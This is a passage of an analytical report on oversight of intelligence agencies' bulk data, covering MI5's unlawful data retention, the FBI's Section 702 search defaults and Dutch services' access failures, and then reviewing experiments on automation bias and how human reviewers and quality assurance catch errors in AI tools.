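MI5's own staff found the problem long before any outsider did. The commissioner who supervised interception at the time inspected MI5 eight days after the November 2014 minute and concluded that its level of compliance was good. He had received a briefing on its deletion arrangements, but only a search of the systems for old files could have shown whether they worked. The Tribunal did not find that MI5 had misled him, and accepted that MI5 had answered his office's enquiries properly, given what it knew.

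MI5 reported the problem to its overseer on 21 February 2019 and later admitted that it should have done so in 2016. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner began an investigation on 18 March. By 5 April, less than three weeks later, he had decided that MI5 had held data "in an undoubted unlawful manner".

The Home Secretary then ordered an independent review by Sir Martin Donnelly, a former senior civil servant. MI5 accepted his recommendations and set up a programme to carry them out. A second independent reviewer, Mary Calam, checked the programme's progress.

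### Why calling it a risk did not help

MI5 conceded that it had broken the rules on reviewing and deleting data between 2016 and 2019. In its defence, a witness said that it had known only of possible failures from late 2015 and of a "very high risk" from May 2016, and had taken substantial steps to reduce the wider risks. Donnelly found that internal reviews had described the lack of a deletion process and MI5's ignorance of what data it held as risks, but had not related them to its legal duties. The board's risk register listed the possibility that MI5 "is held to be failing to comply with its statutory obligations", which treated a finding against MI5 as the risk even though some of its systems were already failing to comply.

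The Tribunal did not accept this language as an excuse. It found that from late 2014 there were serious failings that needed urgent action by MI5's management board. MI5's witness had said the agency became aware of possible failures about a year later than that. An agency can reasonably tolerate some risk of a breach for a time, but once it has kept a file past the deadline for destroying it, the breach has happened and the agency has to report it. If the agency records the breach as a risk, its managers can discuss it every quarter without anyone outside the agency hearing about it.

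The Tribunal did not accept all of the campaigners' arguments. They argued that MI5's failures began by 2012 at the latest and that MI5 deliberately concealed them from 2013. But the Tribunal found that MI5 had reported the failures it discovered between 2010 and 2013 and had proposed remedies that its overseers accepted.

The missing deletion process also affected MI5's warrants. An agency applying for a warrant must assure the minister that it will keep the material no longer than necessary. According to Brick Court Chambers' *Investigatory Powers Tribunal accepts MI5 and Home Secretaries unlawfully issued bulk surveillance* (2023), the Tribunal held that MI5 and successive Home Secretaries had acted unlawfully over several years in relation to such warrants. Privacy International (2023) reports that MI5 had a duty of full and frank disclosure to the minister when it applied. A judge approving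 the warrants could not easily have found the fault either, because the applications described safeguards that the computers did not provide.

Courts depend on the same assurances. Liberty's *Landmark Snoopers’ Charter ruling exposes years of rule-breaking by MI5* (2023) says that MI5 had also breached its duty of candour to the Tribunal in an earlier case about its use of bulk data.

### The FBI searched foreign intelligence by default

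Section 702, the US law on collecting foreigners' communications, does not allow agencies to target Americans. But foreigners write to Americans, so the collected data includes Americans' messages. FBI staff may search this data for an American's name without a warrant if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime.

Until 2021, the FBI's search software included Section 702 data by default. An agent with access to that data might check whether the bureau already had a file on a possible informant. Her search would cover Section 702 data as well as ordinary case files unless she remembered to exclude it. The rule required her to have a good reason for searching that data, but the software did not require her to opt in. Staff could also run a long list of names as a single batch, so one poor decision could produce thousands of improper searches.

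Justice Department lawyers found improper searches by reviewing samples, and the surveillance court later disclosed some of these searches in published opinions. According to The Record, FBI staff had searched for information about a member of the House Intelligence Committee, the George Floyd protests of 2020 and defendants in the January 6 attack on the Capitol.

For years, nobody outside the FBI knew how many of its searches concerned Americans. The law firm Wiley explains in *FBI Warrantless Searches of US Persons under FISA Over Reported* (2022) that the FBI was exempt from a reporting duty that applied to other agencies. It could produce a count only after it changed its systems to record whether a search term concerned an American. Before then, reviewers could find individual improper searches but had no total to compare them with.

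In 2021 the FBI reversed the default, so that users had to choose to include Section 702 data. It also began to require a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. The new default prevents accidental searches without relying on anyone's judgement. The approval requirement adds a check on large searches that somebody has deliberately proposed, but it works only if the lawyer examines the reasons for them. Neither change would necessarily stop an agent who deliberately looked up a neighbour and invented a justification.

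### How much of the fall came from the redesign?

The official counts fell sharply after the changes. The Record and an Associated Press article in Newsday quote the 2021 figure from an official report. The later figures come from *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*, a fact sheet from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. The first three reporting years run from December to November.

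| Year | FBI searches for Americans in Section 702 data |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The redesign does not explain all of the 96 per cent drop in the count between 2021 and 2022. Newsday reports that about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches concerned potential victims in a single investigation into attempted cyber intrusions on critical infrastructure. That investigation accounts for about two-thirds of the drop. Without it, the count would still have fallen by 89 per cent, from roughly 1.06 million to 119,383.

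A change in counting methods can also mislead. Nextgov's *FBI Ran Over 3 Million Searches on Americans' Electronic Data* (2022) gives the first published figure for 2021, 3,394,053. The FBI had counted every search, so a name that two agents looked up counted twice. ODNI (2023) then adopted a method closer to other agencies' methods and published the old and new figures side by side. The table uses the new method for both 2021 and 2022, so the change in method did not cause the fall between them. Comparing the first published 2021 figure with the 2022 figure of 119,383 would exaggerate the fall.

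A shortage of data to search is unlikely to explain the fall. CyberScoop's *FBI queries for Americans’ digital data drops* reports that the number of foreign targets had nearly doubled since 2018, reaching 246,073 in 2022. But the FBI also introduced new training and guidance, and its staff knew that Congress and the court were watching them. Because these changes came close together, the annual totals cannot show how much each contributed. The 2021 reporting year also includes several months after the new default took effect, so it is not a clean baseline. A better test would compare weekly searches just before and after the default changed, leaving out the large cyber investigation.

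The default still probably prevented many searches. It seems unlikely that training alone would have cut the remaining million by almost nine-tenths in a year, while a setting that stops unintended searches easily could. The much smaller totals for 2024 and 2025 need another explanation, because the default had changed years earlier. One possible explanation is a law Congress passed in April 2024, which generally requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve a search for an American beforehand.

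The total number of searches rose by about a third in 2025. The Record reports that 38 per cent of searches returned any data in 2024 and 28 per cent in 2025. By these approximate percentages, about 2,100 searches returned data in each year, so almost all of the increase seems to have come from searches that found nothing. Agents may have had weaker reasons for searching, or they may have been checking more people who turned out to have no connection to a foreign target.

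All these totals depend on what the FBI's software records as a search. Later reviews found search functions that the bureau had not logged as searches. For example, an agent could open a foreign target's messages and filter them to show only those exchanged with one named American. She would learn what a search for that American would have told her, but the official count would not include it if the filter left no record. A low total is reassuring only if someone has checked that the software logs every way of looking up a person.

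The FBI says it has made significant reforms. Officials also argue that authorised staff use these searches to find foreign intelligence and evidence of crimes more efficiently. The cyber investigation partly supports this, since the searches concerned possible victims whom the bureau may have wanted to warn. CyberScoop reports that critics in Congress and civil-liberties groups still wanted changes to the law. They can hold that position even if the redesign worked, because an agency can reverse a software setting much more easily than Congress can repeal a warrant requirement. The 2024 law extended Section 702 for only two years, so the argument returned to Congress in 2026.

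### Dutch staff could open data without permission

AIVD and MIVD use three access levels for bulk datasets. Staff may use a dataset at the standard level if they need it for their work. At the restricted level, a team needs permission, which lasts for up to 12 months. At the strictly restricted level, the head of the team must also approve the search terms, with reasons.

The rules on keeping data depend on how a service obtained it. If it used a general power, for example by buying a dataset or receiving one from an informant, it must consider whether to remove the dataset after 36, 24 or 12 months, with the shortest period for the most sensitive data. If it used a special power such as hacking, it must destroy the dataset after 18 months, though a minister can repeatedly extend this period by a year.

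*Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), which the review committee CTIVD adopted on 11 June, examines how the services applied these rules. Access controls worked adequately at the standard level, which covers the least sensitive datasets. They were inadequate at the two stricter levels, which cover the datasets that reveal most about people, because weaknesses in the software and procedures allowed some staff to reach data without valid permission. CTIVD found several such cases and judged them unlawful.

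The log recorded who had queried which data, which was enough to investigate a leak. But the rules on permission had changed over time and staff had moved between departments, so an inspector often could not tell whether a staff member had been entitled to the data on the day they opened it. The log also did not distinguish between finding a record in a search and using it afterwards.

Some datasets stayed in use after they were due to be reviewed for removal. MIVD also held data that nobody was managing and that had no valid end date. CTIVD could not establish which datasets this data came from, and MIVD destroyed it during the investigation. Part of the problem was that some of the services' systems removed data automatically when its retention period ended, while others required an employee to make it inaccessible by hand.

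Even records deleted on time could remain in the raw data. Before analysts use a bulk dataset, technical staff remove the parts that are clearly irrelevant, to protect people of no interest to the services. CTIVD found that the services kept the raw data, including the removed records, for a disproportionately long time. Only a few technical staff had access to it, so the intrusion was smaller than if analysts had used it.

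### Data used outside the bulk rules

Some departments exempted their bulk datasets from the rules. They argued that they used the data only to support the services' work, for example by improving models or applications, and not directly to produce intelligence. They therefore set no access level and applied no legal time limit. CTIVD found no legal basis for the exemption and judged the practice unlawful, but it accepted that separating support staff from intelligence teams was a reasonable safeguard in practice.

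The campaign group Bits of Freedom concludes in *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* that the services appear to be training their own AI with citizens' data. This is a plausible reading of "improving models", but CTIVD did not describe the models or say how many people's records the departments had used.

The law encourages services to sort datasets by the power used to collect them, which is a poor guide to how intrusive they are. CTIVD found that datasets from general powers were more often in the two stricter access levels than those from special powers, which suggests that they contained sensitive data more often. Yet the rules on keeping datasets from general powers are looser. A purchased dataset of phone locations can stay in use for years with internal reviews, while a less revealing list from a hacked computer needs a minister's approval after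 18 months. CTIVD recommended that lawmakers base the rules on how far a dataset intrudes on people's rights.

CTIVD reached these findings by working in the services' own systems, reading their policies and permissions, and examining a sample of datasets chosen by risk. The services had already discovered and reported most of the access incidents. The sample contained no prohibited records, such as data about health or religion, and CTIVD saw no signs of improper algorithms or unusual use. However, the finding on unusual use is weaker than the findings on missed reviews, because it relied partly on the same logs that often could not show whether access was authorised.

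### What the Dutch ministers accepted and refused

CTIVD made 13 recommendations. An internal ministry note, published with the Dutch government's reply of 1 July 2026, calls this exceptionally many for the committee. Ministers accepted 12 at least in part. The services are building an application that should end a team's access when its permission expires. They also promised better logs, although the level of detail will depend on what is technically feasible. They said that they had completed the overdue reviews.

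Another accepted recommendation concerns data lineage, a record of where each piece of data came from and where it went. With good lineage, a service could see which facts in a finished report came from which bulk dataset. It could then show that a dataset was useful enough to keep, or notice that nobody had benefited from it. Ministers agreed to investigate the options but warned about storage capacity, cost and security.

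CTIVD asked the agencies for a framework for deciding when particular datasets needed to be assessed together. The agencies refused, arguing that the regulation requires a separate assessment of each dataset and that looking at all of them in combination would push nearly harmless ones into the stricter levels. This would be a good objection to a rule that required every combination to count, but CTIVD had not asked for one. Without a framework, staff may continue to classify each dataset separately, even when two nearly harmless ones are revealing together.

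Ministers said the support datasets were mainly technical and contained very little about individuals. They accepted that the exemption had no legal basis, but did not promise to stop using it at once. Instead, the services would talk to CTIVD about how to handle the period before a new law.

The ministers defended the services by stressing that bulk data is essential, for example for identifying people involved in Russian sabotage. They pointed out that the services had found many of the problems themselves, and CTIVD agreed that the legal safeguards were adequate on paper. The ministers also said that scattered systems and administrative pressure had increased the risk of human error. That explanation is partly right, but someone can mistakenly open a dataset the day after her team's permission expires only if the software has not removed her access.

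Bits of Freedom was less forgiving because the services had previously kept data too long. After the group complained, CTIVD's complaints department ordered the services in 2022 to destroy five bulk datasets. According to the ministry's note, this was the department's only binding decision up to June 2026. The order removed those datasets without giving the services a system to delete later ones on time.

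### What a reviewer of individual results could have seen

Most of these failures did not make the results wrong. An analyst might find a suspect's correct telephone number in a record that MI5 should have destroyed two years earlier. Checking the number against another source would confirm it, so she would have no reason to suspect a problem.

| Failure | Could a reviewer see it in one result or search? | What check would reveal it? |
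|---|---|---|
| MI5 kept data too long | Only if the result showed when the grounds for keeping it ended | Compare all stored data with its deletion dates |
| An FBI agent searched for someone without a good reason | Yes, if the agent had recorded a reason | Review a sample of searches |
| FBI software included Section 702 data by default | Unlikely, because each case could look like one person's carelessness | Examine the settings and compare searches across users |
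| An FBI search function left no log entry | No | Try every function and see whether it writes to the log |
| Dutch staff opened data without permission | Only if the record included their permissions on that day | Match all access against past permissions |
| A Dutch service missed a review date | No | Check a complete register of datasets |
| Dutch departments exempted support data from the rules | No, because the data did not go directly into intelligence results | Ask every department what it holds and why |

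Reviewing individual cases was most useful for finding the FBI's improper searches. A reviewer had to read the name to see that one search concerned a member of Congress, and then ask why an agent had run it. The count of three million searches would not have revealed this, though it helped show the scale of the searching once the bureau changed its software to record which searches concerned Americans.

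Checks on a whole system can miss data because they usually start from a list of what the agency holds. Dutch staff have to recognise a possible bulk dataset and report it to a specialist team before the special rules apply. An unreported dataset will not appear in the register, so an inspector who checks every entry will still miss it. MI5 likewise did not understand what data its environment contained. An inspector therefore has to search the storage itself for data missing from the list.

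## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Reviewers should find wrong results easier to catch than the hidden failures at MI5, the FBI and the Dutch services. Many laws and policies assume that people will catch wrong results reliably. In experiments, people catch only some of a machine's mistakes, and they also reject some correct results. How often they do each varies with the task, the people and how their employer organises the work.

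### Green's argument against relying on reviewers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argued that governments were relying on human oversight as a safeguard even though it did not work. He examined 41 laws, bills, official guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

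Green argues that a restriction on solely automated decisions gives the least protection, because an agency can avoid it by having an official approve whatever decision the computer produces. Britain's data-protection rule for the intelligence services, described earlier, has this weakness.

Giving officials real discretion does not help if they use it badly. Green cited research on London police trials of live facial recognition, in which officers judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges, by contrast, often overruled tools that recommended releasing a defendant before trial, and they tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

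Policies that call for meaningful involvement usually rely on reviewers to understand the tool and to weigh its advice against everything else they know. Green found little evidence that people can do this. In some experiments, an explanation of the tool's reasoning made people trust the tool more even when it was wrong. Training reduced automation bias, or undue deference to the machine, but did not eliminate it. He also repeated a point that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made about industrial automation in 1983, that organisations install a machine because it does a job better than the staff and then ask the same staff to check whether it is right.

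Green also argued that these policies make bad tools easier to adopt and defend. His example is a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false match by a facial recognition system. The companies behind the system and the city's police chief blamed the human investigation, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The leaders who had chosen the technology were therefore blaming the officers who used it, whereas respondents to the British police survey feared that officers would blame the AI for mistakes.

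Green used "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment when an algorithm produces a particular result. His evidence therefore counts against relying on people to check results, but not against warrants, outside inspectors or the power to switch a tool off. Much of it came from courts, police forces and laboratory tasks. Some of it supported human review, such as the finding that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Green wanted agencies to show that a reviewer could do the job before they relied on one, not to let machines work unsupervised.

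### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission when she follows wrong advice from the machine, for example by confirming a false match. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the machine raised no alarm. For example, she might not open a folder of photographs that a program has wrongly marked "no weapons".

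People also reject correct advice from machines, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. False alarms make such mistakes more likely. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, notes that false alarms are a common reason people stop relying on an automated aid.

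A very reliable tool causes a different problem. If a translation program is right 999 times in 1,000, the person checking it will spend nearly all her time confirming correct translations, and she may no longer be reading closely when a mistake appears. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a European Data Protection Supervisor paper on human oversight, calls this loss of vigilance well documented. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving a tool therefore reduces the number of mistakes, but reviewers may be less likely to catch each one that remains.

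### What recent experiments found

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and asked them to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether each belonged to their own side or an enemy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds per picture. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right. They compared the cadets with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022, as part of a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries.

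When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets followed it about 8.3 per cent of the time and members of the public about 18.2 per cent, according to the researchers' statistical model. These estimates come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide. The paper's lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are shares of all trials in that analysis, including those in which the advice was right.

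The cadets failed to switch to correct advice in 44.4 per cent of the trials analysed, and the public in 45.1 per cent. This is a rough measure of algorithm aversion, because it also counts people who felt sure of their first answer. Still, it suggests that the cadets, though more resistant to bad advice, were no more willing than the public to take good advice.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' advantage, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets were better from the start, scoring 77 per cent in the practice rounds against 52 per cent for the public. They also took part three years later, when more people had used AI. The model adjusts for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but it cannot account for every difference between American cadets and young people from nine countries. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, because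 participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, studied how well people catch the kinds of mistakes language models make. They asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse-gas figures taken from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a suggested figure "according to the AI", and decided whether it was right. The researchers had written the suggestions by hand, imitating errors they had found in a language model's output.

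Participants caught 82 per cent of simple slips, such as a wrong digit, and about 77 per cent of figures that came from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error meant applying the rules for what counted as a valid figure, they caught only 31 per cent, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. This is discouraging for intelligence work, where serious mistakes are often of this kind. An analyst will probably notice a garbled telephone number more readily than a fluent summary that presents a rumour as a confirmed report.

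In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected an AI suggestion, and they rejected fewer suggestions as a result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites this as an example of people accepting AI errors to save effort. But overall accuracy was no lower with the extra work (68 per cent) than without it (66 per cent), because participants who had to make corrections also rejected fewer correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than those who liked it, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. Every suggestion was labelled as AI-generated, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have checked a colleague's figures more carefully.

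The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports a much larger effect, from a study by Valerio Capraro and others. When participants had access to AI advice, the share of correct answers fell from 27 to 9 per cent, while confidence rose from 30 to 76 per cent. The share of people willing to answer "I don't know" fell from 44 to 3 per cent. Participants had trusted wrong answers, so these results show what bad advice can do, not AI's average effect. Such reluctance to say "I don't know" would matter a great deal in an intelligence report, because readers depend on the analyst to admit when the evidence doesn't settle a question.

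Specialists aren't necessarily much better at telling good advice from bad. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes an experiment in which dermatologists relied less on incorrect AI advice than on correct advice, but only by about 0.1 of a standard deviation, a very small difference. Those who trusted the system more were more likely to accept its correct advice, but also more likely to abandon their own correct judgement when the system was wrong. Raising or lowering trust alone would therefore reduce one kind of error but increase the other.

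### How far the results apply to intelligence analysts

None of these participants was a serving intelligence analyst. The West Point task comes closest to imagery analysis, but an analyst usually has longer than ten seconds, can consult other sources, and knows that a mistake may get someone killed.

In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, researchers gave 57 master's students in computer science recommendations from real reports by the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre, and varied whether they attributed the advice to a person or an AI. Students tended to disagree more when they believed the advice came from an AI, while those with more security expertise were more likely to agree with a recommendation. The experiment measured agreement, so it does not show how well the students could spot a mistake.

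Airport baggage screeners, like intelligence analysts, are security professionals who look for rare threats. In a 2019 experiment, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified screeners followed an automated aid much more than novices did, by about 1.6 standard deviations. The comparison included only 12 certified screeners. The result suggests that professional experience need not make people more sceptical of machines. It is not by itself evidence of automation bias, because following an aid is sensible when the aid is right.

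Laboratory studies may exaggerate automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that nine of the studies it collected found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine asked crowdworkers to do tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The four that found no bias all gave experts a task that fitted their work. Some studies did find automation bias in experts doing familiar tasks, but the evidence was much weaker.

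Experts can still go wrong on tasks they know well. The EDPS describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong.

The percentages from these experiments are therefore poor estimates of how intelligence analysts would perform, but the general tendencies probably apply to them. Analysts have better reasons than crowdworkers to take care, and they know more about their subject. But their evidence is often incomplete, and some of it comes from people who are trying to deceive them. They may also never find out whether they were right, whereas a radiologist may learn this from a later biopsy.

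### Ten thousand names for a hundred people

Even a careful reviewer has a hard job when the people of interest are rare. Suppose an agency searches data on 10 million people, 100 of whom are involved in terrorism. The tool finds 99 of them and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else. Most real tools are probably far less accurate, but this one would still flag about 10,099 people, about 10,000 of them wrongly.

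If a reviewer spends five minutes on each name, the list takes about 842 hours, and she will come across a real suspect about once every eight and a half hours. If she keeps 90 per cent of the real suspects and 5 per cent of the innocent people, about 89 suspects and 500 innocent people remain. The share of real suspects on the list rises from about 1 in 102 to about 1 in 7. Her review removes 9,500 innocent people, but it also removes ten suspects whom the tool had found.

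If the reviewer gets tired, or her manager wants the list sooner, and she accepts half the flags without reading them, about 94 suspects and 5,250 innocent people remain on the list. Compared with reading every flag, this saves the agency about 421 hours and keeps five more suspects, but it also keeps 4,750 more innocent people, or about 960 for each extra suspect.

A reviewer who wanted to lose fewer suspects could do much better by reading every file and keeping more of the doubtful ones. If she kept 95 per cent of suspects and 20 per cent of innocent people, she would also end up with about 94 suspects, but only 2,000 innocent people instead of 5,250.

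A second reviewer could help, depending on the rule for combining the two reviewers' judgements. In the table, each reviewer is assumed to make mistakes at the original rates, independently of the other.

| Way of reviewing the list | Suspects kept | Innocent people kept | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 99 | 10,000 | 0 |
| One reviewer reads every file | 89 | 500 | 842 |
| One reviewer accepts half the flags unread | 94 | 5,250 | 421 |
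| A second reviewer rechecks the names that the first kept | 80 | 25 | 891 |
| Two reviewers read every file, and either can keep a name | 98 | 975 | 1,683 |

Rechecking the remaining names takes only 49 more hours and removes 475 of the 500 innocent people, but it also loses another nine suspects. That loss would be worth accepting before an arrest, but not when the agency is deciding whom to look at next. In practice, reviewers' mistakes are not fully independent. If an innocent man shares a name and birthday with a known terrorist, the coincidence may mislead both reviewers.

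After a hundred false alarms, the reviewer has good reason to expect that the next name on the list is another one, and she may start to dismiss real suspects. If she kept only 70 per cent of those suspects, about 69 would remain. A person checking a reliable translation program is instead tempted to accept whatever it produces, because nearly everything she sees is correct. An agency therefore needs to know roughly how often a tool is right before it can tell which mistake its reviewers are likely to make.

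Reviewing the list will not find the suspect whom the tool missed. He is among the nearly 10 million people it did not flag, and reading all their files at five minutes each would take more than 830,000 hours. The reviewer also could not tell whether the tool had missed one suspect or 40. If it had missed 40, the list would contain 10,060 names instead of 10,099, and she would have no reason to notice. The agency would have to test the tool itself to learn how many suspects it misses.

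### When review works better

Critics of Green can reply that much of his evidence describes badly organised review. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a 2023 review, reports that people who make many decisions with an algorithm's help can adjust how much they rely on it, based on its performance and their own confidence. In some experiments, they came close to the best possible strategy. Green expected further research to produce some improvement.

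The EDPS takes a similar view, although it agrees with Green that adding a person does not make a system safe. It adopts four conditions from a 2024 study by Sterz and others: reviewers need the means to intervene, the information to judge the result, the authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role. It adds practical measures such as enough time, training on examples of failure, and a second reviewer. The evidence varies a good deal between measures.

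Reviewers need enough time to open and check each file, but it is less clear how much extra time helps. Beck and colleagues found almost no simple correlation between time spent and accuracy. When they allowed for differences between participants, they found that those who took longer were more accurate and missed fewer errors, but also rejected more correct figures. People may also take longer because they are conscientious, so an agency that doubled the time for each file could not count on the same improvement.

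Reviewers do better when they can check the machine's answer against something else. In the experiment on emissions figures, participants caught most of the errors that they could detect by comparing the machine's suggestion with the table. When a tool flags someone as a suspected terrorist, a reviewer can do the equivalent by checking the original message or photograph, and preferably also a source that does not rely on the same data as the tool.

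An explanation from the machine is a poor substitute for this kind of evidence. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Wrong recommendations with simple explanations significantly reduced the accuracy of their choices. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations do reduce over-reliance when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that points the analyst to the sentence behind a claim could therefore help, because she can read it and judge the claim herself.

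It also helps reviewers to know how often the tool is right. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), participants read transcripts from a game show and tried to spot lies with an AI adviser's help. With a poor adviser, they were less accurate than they were unaided, but they recovered once the researchers told them how well it performed. In the West Point experiment, cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers when they heard that the source of the advice had been extensively tested, although the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice independently of that claim. Reviewers need honest test results, because a careful reviewer may be more likely than a careless one to defer to a false assurance.

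Reviewers can have formal authority to reject a machine's output but little practical ability to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into groups that received different levels of support. The EDPS reports that advisers could overrule the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads and unclear guidelines, and some managers discouraged or prohibited them from doing so. In Australia, staff who were supposed to check automated welfare debts often sent them out without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

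Even reviewers who are free to reject a machine's recommendations may not use that freedom as the policy intends. The EU's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, and gave some of them recommendations from either a biased system or one designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS, they were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests above fairness. Reviewers at an intelligence agency that fears missing an attack may keep every doubtful name, as analysts' stated preferences would suggest. Managers would have to make clear that clearing innocent people is also part of the job.

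To judge whether reviewers are using their authority, an auditor has to compare how often they agree with the tool against how often the tool is right. The number of refusals is not a good measure by itself. An external audit of Viogén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases, which could reflect a good tool or inattentive officers. In the example of 10,099 names, a good reviewer would agree with fewer than 6 per cent of the flags, so a reviewer who agreed with 95 per cent would barely be checking.

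Feedback lets reviewers learn how much to trust a tool. *Adapting to the algorithm* reports experiments in which people who received more feedback and training relied more on the algorithm's recommendations. This is good evidence that feedback can overcome unjustified distrust, but it doesn't show that feedback would help people catch an algorithm's rare mistakes. Intelligence reviewers also get little feedback in the ordinary course of their work. For example, a suspect whom a reviewer wrongly clears may never come to the agency's attention again.

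To keep screeners alert, airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and tell screeners at once whether they spotted them. An intelligence agency could similarly mix past cases with known answers into a reviewer's queue. This would give her a reason to stay alert and let her managers measure how many suspects she keeps and how many innocent people she clears. The EDPS recommends the method but gives no figures for how much it improves detection. Reviewers might also learn to recognise the planted cases, and their scores would then overstate how well they review real ones.

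Researchers have found that people are less likely to over-rely on a machine if they make their own judgement before seeing its answer. Green mentioned this as a promising approach, and the EDPS notes that some radiologists already work this way. But it doesn't remove the problem, since every West Point participant answered before seeing the advice and wrong advice still changed some of their answers. That experiment can't show how much judging first helped, because nobody in it saw the advice first.

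The method is also difficult to apply to a list of flagged people. The agency cannot ask an analyst to judge 10 million people before running the search, and a reviewer who receives the list already knows that the machine flagged everyone on it. She can still read each person's file and write down her own conclusion before seeing the machine's score or reasons. If the list also included some unflagged people, she could not assume that the machine had flagged them all. Both measures take extra time, so an agency might reserve them for decisions such as arrests and new surveillance, where mistakes do the most harm.

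### Making agencies prove that review works

As a remedy, Green proposed that before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and then provide evidence that people could oversee it and that their decisions improved with its help. The agency would test the arrangement first on members of the public, because this is quick and cheap, and then on the practitioners who would use it. It would submit a report to the public or a democratically accountable body for approval. After adopting the tool, it would keep monitoring how staff responded to it.

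An intelligence agency could do most of this testing in secret. It could give analysts old cases with known answers, some with the tool and some without, and count the mistakes in each group. It could not publish details that would help its targets avoid detection, so a security-cleared commissioner or parliamentary committee would have to examine the results. That would be a weaker check than public approval and would depend on overseers having the expertise to question the agency's test. But the results would be more useful to them than a policy stating that a human reviews every result.

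Better review cannot answer Green's remaining objection. Even a reviewer who never made a mistake could be helping an agency run a search that it should not have run, and her accuracy would make the search easier to defend. Those who authorise the search need to decide whether to search the data of 10 million people, and they need to do so before the reviewer receives any names.

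## What should quality assurance test?

Quality assurance has to cover the data, the tool and the finished intelligence. Reviewers see only what a tool shows them, so somebody also has to test the tool on cases with known answers. Good test results mean little if the data was faulty, and an accurate tool can still contribute to a misleading report. A tool might, for example, rank 10,000 intercepted messages by how likely they are to concern an arms shipment, then pass the top 100 to a language model, which drafts a summary for an analyst.

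### Data that resembles the work

Testers first need to know where the data came from and how it was processed, which lineage records like those CTIVD recommended would show. A machine-translated message may contain translation errors, and a language model may have written a document found on the internet. Without lineage records, testers can't tell whether an error began in the data or in the tool.

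Missing data can make a guilty person look innocent. If an agency intercepts two of a country's three telephone networks, a smuggler who moves to the third will seem to have stopped making calls. Testers can look for gaps by comparing the number of messages from each source with the number they expect. They should also check whether the gaps affect some groups more than others.

Labels need checking too, because the program learns from them and testers use them to score it. Suppose two analysts separately read the same 1,000 messages, and each marks 30 as relevant to arms smuggling, but only 15 messages appear on both lists. They agree on 97 per cent of the messages, because most are plainly irrelevant, but on only a third of the 45 that at least one of them marked. A program trained on either analyst's labels would learn that person's idea of relevance, so the agency should settle the definition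 before it trains anything.

The training and test data must also resemble the data the program will handle in real use, but the test messages should be new to the program. If one smuggler forwarded the same message to eight people, and some copies are in the training set and others in the test set, the program can score well by recognising the text. Testers can avoid this by keeping each smuggling network's messages in one set, or by training on older messages and testing on newer ones.

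The test messages should resemble those that analysts will search. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, told a US congressional committee that slang and sarcasm can defeat tools that analyse social media (*Testimony of Jake Laperruque*, 2024). He also warned that a program trained on selective data could send investigators after bad leads while real dangers went unattended. Intelligence data is almost always selective in this way. Known examples of smuggling, for instance, come from smugglers who were caught. A program may learn to find people like them, and testing it on other smugglers who were caught won't show how it performs on more careful ones.

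### Error rates for each group and setting

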